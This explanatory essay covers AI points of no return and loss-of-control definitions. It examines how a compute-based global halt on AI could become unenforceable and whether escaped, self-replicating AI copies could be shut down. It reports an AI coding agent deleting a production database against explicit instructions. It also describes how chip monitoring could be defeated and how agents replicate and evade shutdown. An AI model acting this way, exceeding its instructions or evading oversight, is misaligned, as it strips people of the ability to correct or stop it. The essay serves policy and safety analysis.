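# When an AI catastrophe could no longer be stopped, and how to plan for that possibility

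## What does it mean to say that an AI catastrophe can no longer be stopped?

An AI catastrophe is harm on the scale of a country, or of humanity, that advanced artificial intelligence causes or helps to cause. Most writing on the subject is about how likely such harm is and how to prevent it. A narrower concern is that the world might reach a state in which nobody can stop or correct the AI systems responsible, even though nothing terrible has happened yet. For example, computer chips might have spread too widely for governments to track, or copies of a system might be running on machines outside anyone's control. A system might also be strong enough to resist shutdown, so useful that people refuse to shut it down, or already dangerous without anyone having noticed.

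How an AI model could be stopped depends on what it physically is. A trained model is a file of learned numbers, called weights. Developers produce the weights through training, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers using huge amounts of data. Running the finished model is called inference, and it takes far less hardware at a time. Both training and inference need compute, which means specialised chips and the calculations done on them. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model, so destroying one machine eliminates a model only if no other copy exists. If a government closed every large training site, it would prevent new models from being trained, but existing ones could still be run.

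People can try to stop AI in two ways, and one may remain possible when the other is not. A halt is a coordinated stop to training advanced AI systems and, if necessary, to running them. A corrective intervention is any act that shuts down, retrains, isolates or removes a particular system that is behaving dangerously. If chips are spread across thousands of unregistered sites, nobody may be able to enforce a worldwide halt, but a company can still switch off its own misbehaving model. The reverse can happen with a rogue AI, which is a system that acts outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend. If a rogue AI can self-replicate, meaning that it can copy its weights and software to another machine and start running there, the copies would keep running even if every government agreed to end training.

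### When influence runs out

People can lose the power to change an outcome years before it happens. Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) made this argument in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, which he wrote for people choosing careers with AI risk in mind. Many of them reasoned that if AIs will take over soon, a career that takes a long time to have an impact is a bad choice. Kokotajlo agreed, but thought they should plan around the point of no return, the time after which a given group can no longer significantly reduce the risk, even if the harm comes later. They were instead planning around the date of a takeover in the obvious sense, when AIs have firm political control, order people about and monopolise violence.

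Kokotajlo gives three examples in which a catastrophe can no longer be stopped even though no AI rules the world. In the first, a superhuman AI is still confined to the laboratory, but nobody knows how to give it safe aims, rivals are about to build their own, and there is no time left to persuade them not to. In the second, companies have built weak and narrow AIs into the economy, and so much money depends on them that political opposition blocks any slowdown while safety research falls behind. In the third, which requires very little AI capability other than persuasion, propaganda tools have damaged public reasoning so badly that AI projects and governments will not take the risk seriously.

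These are stories, and Kokotajlo put no probabilities on them. He called it obvious that an intervention has to come before the thing it prevents, and that is close to a truism. The claim worth disputing is that the intervention may have to come years before.

The stories also mix two kinds of failure, which Gabriel Alfour separated in the essay *AI Timelines and Points of no return*. At the hard point of no return, AI systems are powerful and intelligent enough to prevent humanity from turning them off. At the soft point, people do not want to turn them off, perhaps because economies, armed forces or romantic relationships depend on them. Alfour thinks the soft point is roughly as irrecoverable as the hard one and will probably come first.

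Alfour's essay described the soft point of no return as a shortage of political will. People could in theory turn the systems off, but "there is not enough geopolitical will left to do so". A reader reasonably objected that governments without the will this year may find it next year, so the situation could still be reversed. Alfour conceded that the wording was at fault and explained that the term covers only a state of capture so complete that no independent will to govern remains. This answers the objection, but it means that reluctance alone no longer qualifies. Someone who claims that the soft point has passed must show that the reluctance will last, and it is hard to tell permanent capture from reluctance that lasts only a decade.

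Another reader of *AI Timelines and Points of no return* proposed instead that the real point of no return comes when even those in power can no longer find out that a system is misaligned (that its behaviour conflicts with what its makers or users intended), or can no longer act on the discovery. On this view, people can lose the knowledge they need to stop a catastrophe, as well as the strength or will.

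### Loss of control

Governments and their advisers usually write about "loss of control" rather than points of no return, and their definitions differ on whether the loss has to last.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) quotes two definitions of loss of control. The first is from the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission released on 10 July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. The Code defines the risk as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The second is from the 2025 International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment that grew out of the 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park. Under the report's definition, AI systems must come to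 operate outside anyone's control, with "no clear path to regaining control".

Whether loss of control already happens depends on which definition is used. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, applied both to a real case in which a coding system wiped a company's production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. The case arguably fits the EU definition, because the user could not reliably direct the system, but it does not fit the 2025 Report's, because people easily regained control. Readers who see headlines about "loss of control" should check which sense the writer means.

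As Stix and colleagues pointed out, the 2025 wording left open whether a recovery that is possible but extremely costly counts as a clear path. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) resolved this by redefining loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". This definition is the most useful for planning because it includes cases where people could still regain control, but only at extreme cost. It has not replaced the others. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps the phrase about having no clear path, and a policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called the term "loss of control" "poorly defined to date".

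There is more agreement about how control could be lost. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses the 2025 Report's distinction between passive and active loss. In passive loss, competition and trust lead people to hand over important decisions, until those decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. In active loss, AI systems behave in ways that get around or oppose human oversight. Passive and active loss correspond only loosely to Alfour's soft and hard points. For example, a society that hands its power grid and weapons to AI systems purely for convenience has lost control passively, but it may also have given those systems the means to prevent their own shutdown.

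### Apollo's three degrees

Stix and colleagues wanted to replace the yes-or-no question with a scale. They reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of the damage in dollars. They placed each one on two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun, which includes both preventing the AI from doing more and stopping the process it has already started. In an engineered pandemic, for example, the infection would keep spreading even if people switched the AI off within the hour.

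They ended up with three degrees:

- **Deviation**: some harm or inconvenience that people can contain fairly easily, with losses below about $1.4 billion.
- **Bounded loss of control**: great damage that people can contain only with difficulty, and perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control**: events of maximal severity that are also permanent, such as human extinction.

The $1.4 billion line comes from a 2011 US government risk assessment, adjusted for inflation. To fit everything on one graph, Stix and colleagues converted a loss of D dollars into a score of 100 × log₁₀(D) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴). A loss of one dollar scores 0, and a loss of $550 trillion, the top of their scale, scores 100. The $1.4 billion line is at 62, and each tenfold increase in damage adds nearly 7 points.

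The three degrees are useful terms but rough measurements, partly because the graph does not measure persistence separately from severity. The scenarios in the literature rarely included how long a disaster would take to interrupt, so the researchers used the same dollar figure for both. Every scenario therefore sits on the diagonal, and the graph cannot show a low-cost event that nobody can stop or a ruinous one that engineers can end within hours. This is a serious gap for anyone asking whether a catastrophe can be stopped, because the answer depends on persistence. The deviation band is also empty, since the smallest of the 12 scenarios cost about $30 billion. Stix and colleagues left out the gradual disempowerment of humanity as too uncertain, which removes the case nearest to Alfour's soft point. They acknowledge that economic impact may be an imperfect proxy and invite others to improve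 on it.

### Extremely costly, or impossible

For planning, the important distinction within the 2026 definition is between recovery that is extremely costly and recovery that is impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) bases its emergency response scheme on this distinction.

Responders need a plan for a catastrophe that they could stop only by making extreme sacrifices. The first step is containment, in which they cut the rogue AI off from the computers, networks and power it needs to act or spread. The second is neutralisation, the removal of every working or dormant copy. The order matters because containment cannot go on for ever, and if responders reconnect the networks while a dormant copy survives on somebody's home computer, they may have to contain the AI again. The last step is recovery from the damage, including the damage the responders did,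 which could be immense if they had to shut down power or communications.

An impossible case needs no response plan, since by definition none would work. It calls for work beforehand, which Gruetzemacher claims can move a case out of the category. Engineers could build autonomous machines that will not operate without a cryptographic authorisation enforced in the hardware. They could also fit power stations with a physical rapid shutdown that only people can operate. A takeover that would have succeeded without these barriers might then become one that people can fight, though with heavy losses. The barriers rely on physical and mathematical limits, which hold however clever the adversary is. The adversary could still try to persuade a person to let it past them, and the barriers do less to prevent that.

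Humanity could survive an AI catastrophe that can no longer be stopped. Gruetzemacher expects such outcomes to range from dystopias to the complete marginalisation of humanity, and to be permanent in every case.

Gruetzemacher and Alfour disagree about a society that depends on AI too heavily to agree on switching it off. Gruetzemacher classes this as "extremely costly", an accidental loss of control that circuit breakers could manage. These are automatic cut-offs modelled on the ones that suspend stock trading in a crash or shut down a nuclear reactor. Alfour thinks such a society has roughly as little chance of recovering as one facing a hostile superintelligence. The main question is whether the situation still counts as reversible when the switch works but nobody will leave the AI off. An automatic cut-off removes the need for a decision during the crisis, but people must have agreed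 to install it while they still could, and they must resist resetting it soon afterwards. Gruetzemacher's label therefore seems optimistic for the later stages of dependence.

### Impossible for whom?

Saying only that nobody can stop an AI leaves out most of what one needs to know. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They conclude that control comes in degrees and is always relative to who is in control and at what level. One group can have lost control of a situation that another group still controls. People can also lose control through enough disruption, without any AI gaining it.

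Suppose a company's model copies its weights to rented servers in three foreign countries and starts running there. The company can cut the power to its own data centre, but it has no authority over the foreign buildings and no lawful way into them, so it cannot stop the copies alone. The three governments together can order the cloud providers to close the regions where the copies run, and can cut network links while they search. Gruetzemacher similarly distinguishes measures confined to a single data centre, which a developer can take without outside help, from those that need wider restrictions on infrastructure and a coordinated international response.

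Whether the governments can still stop the system depends on the circumstances. If the law gives them no power to close a cloud region, they can do little more than the company. If hospitals and payment systems share the same servers, the governments may have the power to shut them down but be unwilling to accept the disruption. Timing also matters. Gruetzemacher describes a narrow window just after an escape in which a capable system still depends on computers and networks that people can identify. Once it has spread to consumer devices, an order to the cloud providers may achieve little. A complete claim therefore specifies who can no longer stop the system, by what means, within what limit on losses, and after what date.

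People who seem to disagree about whether we are doomed sometimes disagree about only one of the blanks, such as who would act or how. Alfour, for example, thinks that a single G20 country could once have made a ban on superintelligence its priority and led others, but that this is no longer conceivable. A reader replied that it is still easy to imagine, and described a Chinese leader forcing negotiations by threatening war. Their dispute is about one actor and one means, so resolving it wouldn't settle whether a coalition of states could achieve a ban.

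### What makes a system hard to unplug

The people who might do the stopping tend to ask about it more bluntly. Officials at the British Foreign Office asked Oliver Sourbut whether, if AI gets too dangerous, "can we just unplug it?" In the essay *Can't we just unplug it?* Sourbut answered with six properties that make a system hard to switch off:

- **Rapidity**: the system gains power faster than people can react, even if they have access to the switch.
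- **Imperceptibility**: people fail to notice its growing power or its harmful ends until too late.
- **Robustness**: it has no single point of failure, so people must find and disable many parts.
- **Dependence**: other things people value rest on it, and those who would lose them resist its removal.
- **Defence**: weapons, hacking, propaganda or legal protection can deter or defeat an attempt to disable it.
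- **Expansion**: it replicates or grows, which also tends to bring the other properties with it.

Any one of the six can make a system hard to stop if there is enough of it. The system does not need a wish to survive, which is where many discussions of off switches begin. Software engineers already design services to keep running when a machine loses power, and companies compete to make products that customers cannot do without. Sourbut therefore expected dependence, including emotional dependence, to cause trouble soonest, and thought that defence and expansion would more likely come later, with AI systems that understand their own situation. The list is based on analogies with things like invasive species and banks that are too big to fail, so it identifies ways of becoming hard to stop but does not measure how far any AI system has progressed in them.

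### If influence fades gradually

Several of these properties grow by degrees, so one could object that no single point of no return exists. Kokotajlo allowed for this, writing that influence might be lost over several years and that the loss might already have begun. Readers of the post pushed the objection further, and one compared the question to asking when it becomes too late to catch a falling ball, which has no answer until somebody specifies how strong the net is.

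The objection is right that a future historian could record the day an AI seized power, but would have to choose some assumptions before dating the point of no return. The date is still meaningful. Let R(t) be the largest reduction in the probability of catastrophe that a given group could still achieve if it began work at time t, using the means it has and making only sacrifices it would accept. Let ε be the smallest reduction we choose to call significant. The point of no return is the earliest time after which R(t) stays below ε permanently.

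Suppose, using invented numbers, that a group starting today could lower the probability of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, and that this would fall smoothly to 6 points if it started in two years, 3 in four years and 1 in six years. If ε is 5 points, the point of no return falls between the second and fourth years. If ε is 2, it falls between the fourth and sixth. The group therefore has a deadline even though the decline is smooth. Because R(t) must fall below ε "for good", a temporary drop, such as one caused by a lapse in political will, does not count as a point of no return if R(t) later recovers.

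Because t is the time at which work begins, it becomes too late to start slow projects sooner than fast ones. For example, it may already be too late to start a ten-year programme of hardening power grids against a rogue AI while an order to disconnect one data centre would still succeed.

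## What would make a worldwide halt to AI development unenforceable?

Most plans for a worldwide halt to AI development work by controlling chips, because chips are easier to inspect than ideas or files. Training the largest models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive, use as much electricity as a town and come from a handful of factories. A halt that relies on controlling chips becomes unenforceable if somebody can train a dangerous model on chips that inspectors cannot find or do not watch. It also fails if a dangerous model already exists and needs only a few chips to run.

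Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, use the term "Off Switch" for the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that a legitimate authority would need to halt dangerous AI work everywhere on demand, for decades if necessary. Governments could also use it to stop only some activities, or to stop for a shorter time. A full halt might begin with an emergency response to a system that poses an immediate danger, continue as a pause of months to years, and then become a moratorium lasting years or longer. They argue that even people who see no need for a halt today should want the ability to call one.

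Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that regards an eventual halt as the most credible way to avoid human extinction. MIRI staff also wrote the most detailed plan for a halt and the main study of how one could become unenforceable. MIRI therefore has reasons to say that a halt is feasible and that little time is left to arrange it, so its estimates need checking against other people's.

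### How governments would enforce a halt

The detailed plan is a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead it and bring in other countries. If the United States stopped alone, the draft's estimate is that it would gain perhaps six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Enforcement would go roughly like this:

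1. Governments find the existing AI chips through sales records, power consumption, intelligence work, whistleblowers and inspections.
2. They gather every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into monitored data centres. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of AI computing power, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.
3. They ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP (single arithmetic operations), and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²².
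4. They follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre.
5. They restrict research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or make cheating easier.
6. They let rival states verify all this, at first by giving inspectors continuing physical access to the chips.

People could go on using existing models. The cap on training is low by current standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the cap. Scher and colleagues set it there because nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities.

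The 16-chip allowance leaves some room for cheating. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. At half that speed, 16 of them would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so one small cluster is a poor way to break the outright ban. But they would pass 10²² in about a week, with no inspector watching.

Scher and colleagues list the plan's drawbacks. The world would give up useful AI capabilities, the United States would give up its lead, inspectors might learn secrets, and governments would gain monitoring powers that an authoritarian could abuse. The researchers also accept that the political will for the plan does not exist.

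Much of the technology needed to enforce a halt doesn't exist either. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) grades the tools by readiness. Tracking shipments and inspecting data centres face no technological hurdle, but gathering chips into declared data centres would take significant work. Chips that report their own location or limit their own use received the lowest grade, meaning they lack even a functional prototype. A halt that began soon would therefore depend mostly on paperwork and inspectors.

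### How each part could fail

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines what would stop each part of this plan from working. The paper counts a model as "catastrophically dangerous" if it could cause catastrophic harm itself, could substantially help to develop a model that would, or could be modified to do either. It also rates how far governments could reverse each failure.

| Failure | What it defeats | Barnett's rating |
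|---|---|---|
| Governments cannot track existing chips | Finding and gathering chips | Difficult to reverse |
| Governments cannot track new chip production | Following new chips | Difficult to reverse |
| Owners defeat the monitoring | Checking what chips do | Reversible |
| Developers train across many small clusters | The training cap | Difficult to reverse |
| Algorithms keep improving | The training cap | Almost impossible to reverse |
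| A new kind of AI needs far less training compute, or models gain dangerous abilities from longer inference | The training cap | Almost impossible to reverse |
| Research restrictions fail | Keeping the cap effective | Difficult to reverse |
| Somebody trains a catastrophically dangerous model | All controls on training | Almost impossible to reverse |
| Its weights become public, or thieves take them | Controls on who runs it | Almost impossible to reverse |
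| Somebody releases a model that can self-replicate | Controls on where it runs | Almost impossible to reverse |

These are one researcher's judgements, without probabilities, but the pattern is sensible. Governments can, with difficulty, seize chips, close factories and replace monitoring equipment, but they cannot erase knowledge of a training method or recall every copy of a file. Barnett adds five political failures, such as states refusing inspection, that could prevent a halt even if the technical means to enforce it still existed.

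### Chips that nobody can find

Smuggled chips are hard to trace because they leave few accurate records. Governments may add to the problem by stockpiling chips before an expected ban or by keeping inspectors out of military data centres. Even a state that has collected all its chips must convince its rivals that none are missing.

Ownership of AI compute is becoming more concentrated, which in one respect makes a halt easier to enforce. Epoch AI, a research organisation, calculates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Everyone else's share fell from 37% to 29%. But a secret project needs a certain number of chips, whatever share of the world's total they make up. Compute outside the five companies still increased if the world's total grew by more than 28% over that period,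 and Barnett reports that the number of chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) gives a sense of how many frontier AI chips might be unaccounted for. Of 20.2 million chips, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the company that owned them and attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole. The remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller known companies and unknown owners. A project that needed 100,000 chips could be hidden among these, since it would use only 3% of them.

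Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal which building it is in. Epoch AI had matched only 15% of the chips to specific facilities, though it relied on public sources and looked only for large sites. Intelligence agencies with inspection powers should do much better. Satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, mainly because of their cooling equipment, but may miss smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as dangerous training needs fewer chips, finding hidden sites is the first part of enforcement to fail.

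The post *Is a pause enforceable?* gives a qualified yes, as long as a dangerous training run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. That figure assumes that nobody is trying to hide. If someone is, even a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out with full confidence. The smallest site that satellites can reliably detect is more than 600 times the draft treaty's 16-chip limit, so inspectors would have to cover everything in between with sales records, electricity data and informers.

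Chip smuggling is already large enough to matter for enforcing a halt. Barnett cites a March 2026 case in which American prosecutors charged a technology company's co-founder with diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia AI chips to China. If the allegation is true and the chips cost as much as H100s did in 2025, that one operation diverted about 80,000 chips. Legal trade also spreads chips. In May 2026 the United States cleared ten Chinese firms to buy the H200, a successor to the H100.

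Barnett's single rating for this failure, "difficult", covers two different situations. A government that has hidden chips in a few secret facilities can reveal them if it changes its mind, but no single decision can bring back chips that have spread to thousands of small owners. According to the paper, that spread "might be effectively irreversible".

### New factories and defeated monitoring

Tracking new chips is much easier than finding existing ones. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody could currently build a frontier chip factory in secret, because it would be too large and complex. If tracking failed, governments could stop production at the few existing plants.

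A halt would be harder to enforce if many countries acquired chipmaking equipment, or if somebody invented a way to make AI chips without enormous factories. Barnett thinks such an invention is unlikely soon, since new manufacturing processes have taken decades to mature. But if chip production did spread, it would be hard to concentrate again.

Once the chips are in monitored data centres, inspectors have to tell permitted work from forbidden work. A commenter on *Is a pause enforceable?* pointed out that allowing people to use existing models makes this harder, because a busy data centre is no longer suspicious. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its workshop papers describes several partial solutions. One uses a chip's memory use and power consumption to classify its work as training or something else, without reading the data. Another records everything that enters and leaves a data centre in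 scrambled form, which auditors can later check against what the owner declares. A third reproduces a model's outputs exactly, so the owner cannot disguise secret work as random variation.

An owner backed by a government might defeat any of these, and rivals might distrust them even if nobody had defeated them. Barnett rates the failure as reversible because states have a crude fallback, which is to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. This would give up the benefits of running existing AI and make the halt much less popular.

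### Training across many small clusters

Developers have traditionally trained large models in one place because the chips must constantly exchange results over very fast connections, so inspectors can look for big buildings. Newer methods train a separate copy of the model on each cluster of chips and periodically combine the changes. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that such methods cut communication between chips by a factor of 1,000 or more, and that INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet, synchronised only once every 38 minutes. A developer could also divide one run among several cloud companies, none of which would know the run's full size unless they shared information.

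The research continues in public. Barnett cites 2026 papers from frontier AI companies and smaller groups, including one that trained a model with 72 billion weights over the internet among participants who did not have to trust one another.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, by Robi Rahman of MIRI, simulates training AI across many separate clusters. The simulations, which build on published experiments, suggest that a determined developer could exceed every existing or proposed training threshold using clusters too small to trigger monitoring. At the largest scale, this would cost billions of dollars. Someone would still have to buy the chips, so distributed training threatens a halt mainly where governments have already lost track of many of them.

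Governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the permitted cluster size, or asking internet providers to watch for suspicious traffic. The first two would regulate more ordinary computer owners, and a skilled operator might disguise the traffic. Limiting the speed of connections between chips looks less promising than it once did. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes a warning that the usefulness of such limits is "increasingly questionable", since developers can now train large models with about a hundredth of the bandwidth.

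### The same model from fewer chips

Better algorithms and training data reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. A cap on compute therefore allows more capable models every year, even if everyone obeys it, and unmonitored clusters become more useful to people who evade it.

Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today, and that governments leave clusters of up to 16 chips unmonitored. Training the model then takes 100,000 / 16 = 6,250 times as much compute as a 16-chip cluster can supply in a run of the same length. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, and the chips and the length of the run stay the same, a 16-chip cluster could train the model after log(6,250) / log(g) years. That is about 8 years if g = 3 and about 2 years if g = 60.

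Satellites would stop being useful sooner. They reliably detect 10,000 chips, and the run would shrink from 100,000 chips to that number in about two years at the slower rate, or seven months at the faster one.

The two ends of Barnett's range, 3 to 60 times a year, measure different things. The lower figure comes from a 2024 study of models released between 2012 and 2023, which considered only the main phase of training. The higher one comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which estimated 16 to 60 for models from 2023 to 2025 and included the additional training that developers do after the main phase. A commenter on the forum LessWrong called this an overestimate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three other estimates, all between about 3 and 4 times a year.

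Epoch AI's independent review, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, suggests even greater uncertainty. The published estimates it covers, including their error bars, range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its own best guess is 10-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold. In the example, 10-fold means just under 4 years, and the 80% interval means about 2 to nearly 13 years. The data are poor because companies rarely disclose how much compute they used, and because models soon score too highly on any one test for it to track progress over many years.

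The calculation also omits several factors, some of which would lengthen the delay. The fastest estimates are for matching abilities that another model already has. A common way to do this is distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. In an early case described by Epoch AI, distillation preserved 97% of a model's capabilities with 3% of the compute. A halt would stop anyone from building the next large model to copy, so the compute needed for the first dangerous model might not fall nearly as fast. Some improvements also help more on bigger runs. In one set of experiments, switching from an older design to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 6 at a small scale and 26 at a scale thirty times larger. A 16-chip cluster may therefore gain less than the headline rate implies.

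The estimate also leaves out factors that would shorten it. Cheats can get by with fewer chips if they train for longer, because a 30-month run needs a tenth as many as a three-month run. They can also link several clusters or buy better chips. Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone was worth about two years of ordinary progress, and say that another such advance might arrive with little warning. More speculatively, Barnett raises the possibility of a different kind of AI that needs far less compute from the start. Models can also become more capable by running for longer on each problem, which a cap on training does not limit. But if that takes a large cluster, it would happen in a data centre that inspectors already watch.

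The calculation describes what happens if research goes on as usual, which is why the draft treaty restricts research. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier, so a government would struggle to recruit many of them in secret. MIRI's *Summary* mentions more than 20 ways to check on research, including international search warrants and automated reviews of training code, and identifies whistleblower protection as the easiest to introduce. All this assumes that people do the research. AI systems that can do it themselves would not appear in a register of scientists, and they would need only inference to make progress.

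### Is compute still a usable lever?

The case that a halt is enforceable depends on how much of the system remains under physical control. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, monitoring known chips and tracking new ones would still work as dangerous training runs come to need less computing power, because inspectors can deal with each chip individually. If the monitoring fails, the authorities can cut power to the whole site. They would need to search for hidden chips only once, at the start, because new ones could no longer reach hidden sites. The analysis is a best case because it covers only technical feasibility and excludes consumer graphics cards.

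Governments may also have quick ways to gain time. The essay *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes several measures they could impose at data centres. One is to recompute a model's outputs and check that they match, which leaves almost no room to smuggle out data for a secret training run. The essay argues that any one of these measures would probably make training infeasible with current algorithms, and that working around them would take at least a year. Governments could use that year to develop sturdier measures. The estimate is a guess, and it excludes the case in which AI is already speeding up AI research.

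The opposing case is that frontier training will not always need large, visible clusters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls the assumption of centralised training "increasingly fragile" and says governments could lose the ability to detect frontier runs within a decade. It also cites a stronger objection from a critic named Mueller, who regards AI compute as ordinary distributed computing, so controlling it would require total control of the world's computing infrastructure. Mueller considers this unrealistic at best.

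Mueller's objection is overstated for 2026. A halt only has to cover collections of chips that could produce a dangerous model, not every computer, and for the largest training runs those collections are still enormous and mostly held by a few companies. The objection becomes stronger as efficiency improves and training spreads across more locations. Both sides could therefore be right about different years, and estimates of algorithmic progress are too imprecise to show when the objection would become correct. Barnett acknowledges that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many.

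### When the dangerous model already exists

Every control on training comes too late once somebody has trained a catastrophically dangerous model. Barnett points out that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on a few. Governments would therefore also have to monitor inference, across much smaller clusters in far more places.

A developer can delete a model's weights but cannot prove to anyone else that no copy remains. An inspector who watches a disk being wiped learns only about that disk. Ordinary training spreads copies of the model across many chips and saves many intermediate versions. The largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Tamper-proof logs would help, but an attacker might still reconstruct the weights from physical traces such as a chip's power use. The developer is better placed to do this than any outsider because it owns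 the building, and it may want to keep the model. Surveillance that begins after training also cannot rule out an earlier theft.

Barnett concludes that verifying the deletion of an AI model is an unsolved problem. This weakens a halt between rivals even if everyone is honest. If China had truly deleted a dangerous model, the United States would still have to plan for the possibility that it had not, so it might keep its own.

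Open-weight models make a halt harder to enforce because anybody can download their weights and remove their safeguards. If a developer has shared the weights with only a few people, the authorities might be able to stop them from spreading further, but they can't once thousands of people have downloaded them.

So the time between the first dangerous model in a company's data centre and an equally capable one on the internet matters a great deal. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The lag varies with the test. For cyber capabilities, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding of six to seven months, while a British government institute put the lag at four to seven, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). *How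 far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which are harder for developers to prepare for. On any of these figures, governments would have less than a year to recognise the danger and prevent the release of an equivalent model.

A small cluster could run many of these models. Sixteen H100s have about 1.3 terabytes of memory in total, enough for the one-terabyte models that Barnett describes. Making a model larger does little to prevent this. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights and was by far the largest open-weight model at the time (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). Compressed to four bits per weight, it would need about 1.4 terabytes, slightly more than sixteen H100s have. It would fit easily on sixteen H200s, which calculate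 at the same speed but have more memory.

Barnett's plan leaves existing models in use because it treats them as not catastrophically dangerous. This is a weak point because the definition of a catastrophically dangerous model includes any model that can substantially help to develop a dangerous successor, and AI companies are trying to build such models. What counts as substantial help is a matter of judgement. If a model in use today can already help that much, a halt that controls only training would be too weak from the start.

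## Can copies of an AI running outside its developer's control be shut down?

Halting training does not stop a model that is already running on machines its developer cannot reach. Someone might have stolen the weights, someone might have downloaded an open-weight model and told it to spread, or an AI system might have copied itself out without being told to. The cause makes little difference to removal, because someone still has to find the copies and shut each one down.

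### What a copy needs to keep running

An escaped system needs its weights and the software that lets a model run commands and use tools. It needs a machine with enough memory on its chips to run the model, and either money to rent that machine or stolen access to it. It must also keep running when accounts lapse, hardware fails or technicians reinstall servers, and stay hidden from anyone willing and able to switch it off.

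Getting the weights is a one-time task, but the other needs last as long as the copy runs. If the rent goes unpaid, the copy stops, but its file may survive on a disk and the copy could start again later. Responders therefore need neutralisation as well as containment.

### The argument that nobody could switch it off

In 2024, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, gave the first full statement of this danger, which it called the rogue replication threat model. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes METR as treating AI agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. An agent is a model connected to tools so that it can carry out a long task by itself. Once an agent has spread to machines with many owners, no single owner can stop it, and someone has to disable each copy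 separately.

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) discuss AI agents in general. They argue that an organisation can control all the agents on its own systems, but that other people hold the useful controls on open networks with no central authority.

Several of the conditions behind the argument have changed since 2024. No model could then complete every step of copying itself to a new machine, but some now can, at least in a laboratory. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are now capable enough that a system doesn't have to escape from a leading company first. The hardware is also cheaper, and one of these models runs on a single data-centre chip.

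Anthropic and OpenAI have relaxed their formal checks on autonomous replication. Anthropic's safety policy originally included this ability among its thresholds for stricter safeguards. Air and colleagues report that the company downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from the thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so the ability no longer delays a release.

### Testing the steps separately

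The British government's AI Security Institute has tested models on individual steps of replication, such as passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing time from a cloud provider. In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute reported that the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time across 11 tasks. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were better at obtaining money and compute than at installing themselves on a new machine and keeping their access to it.

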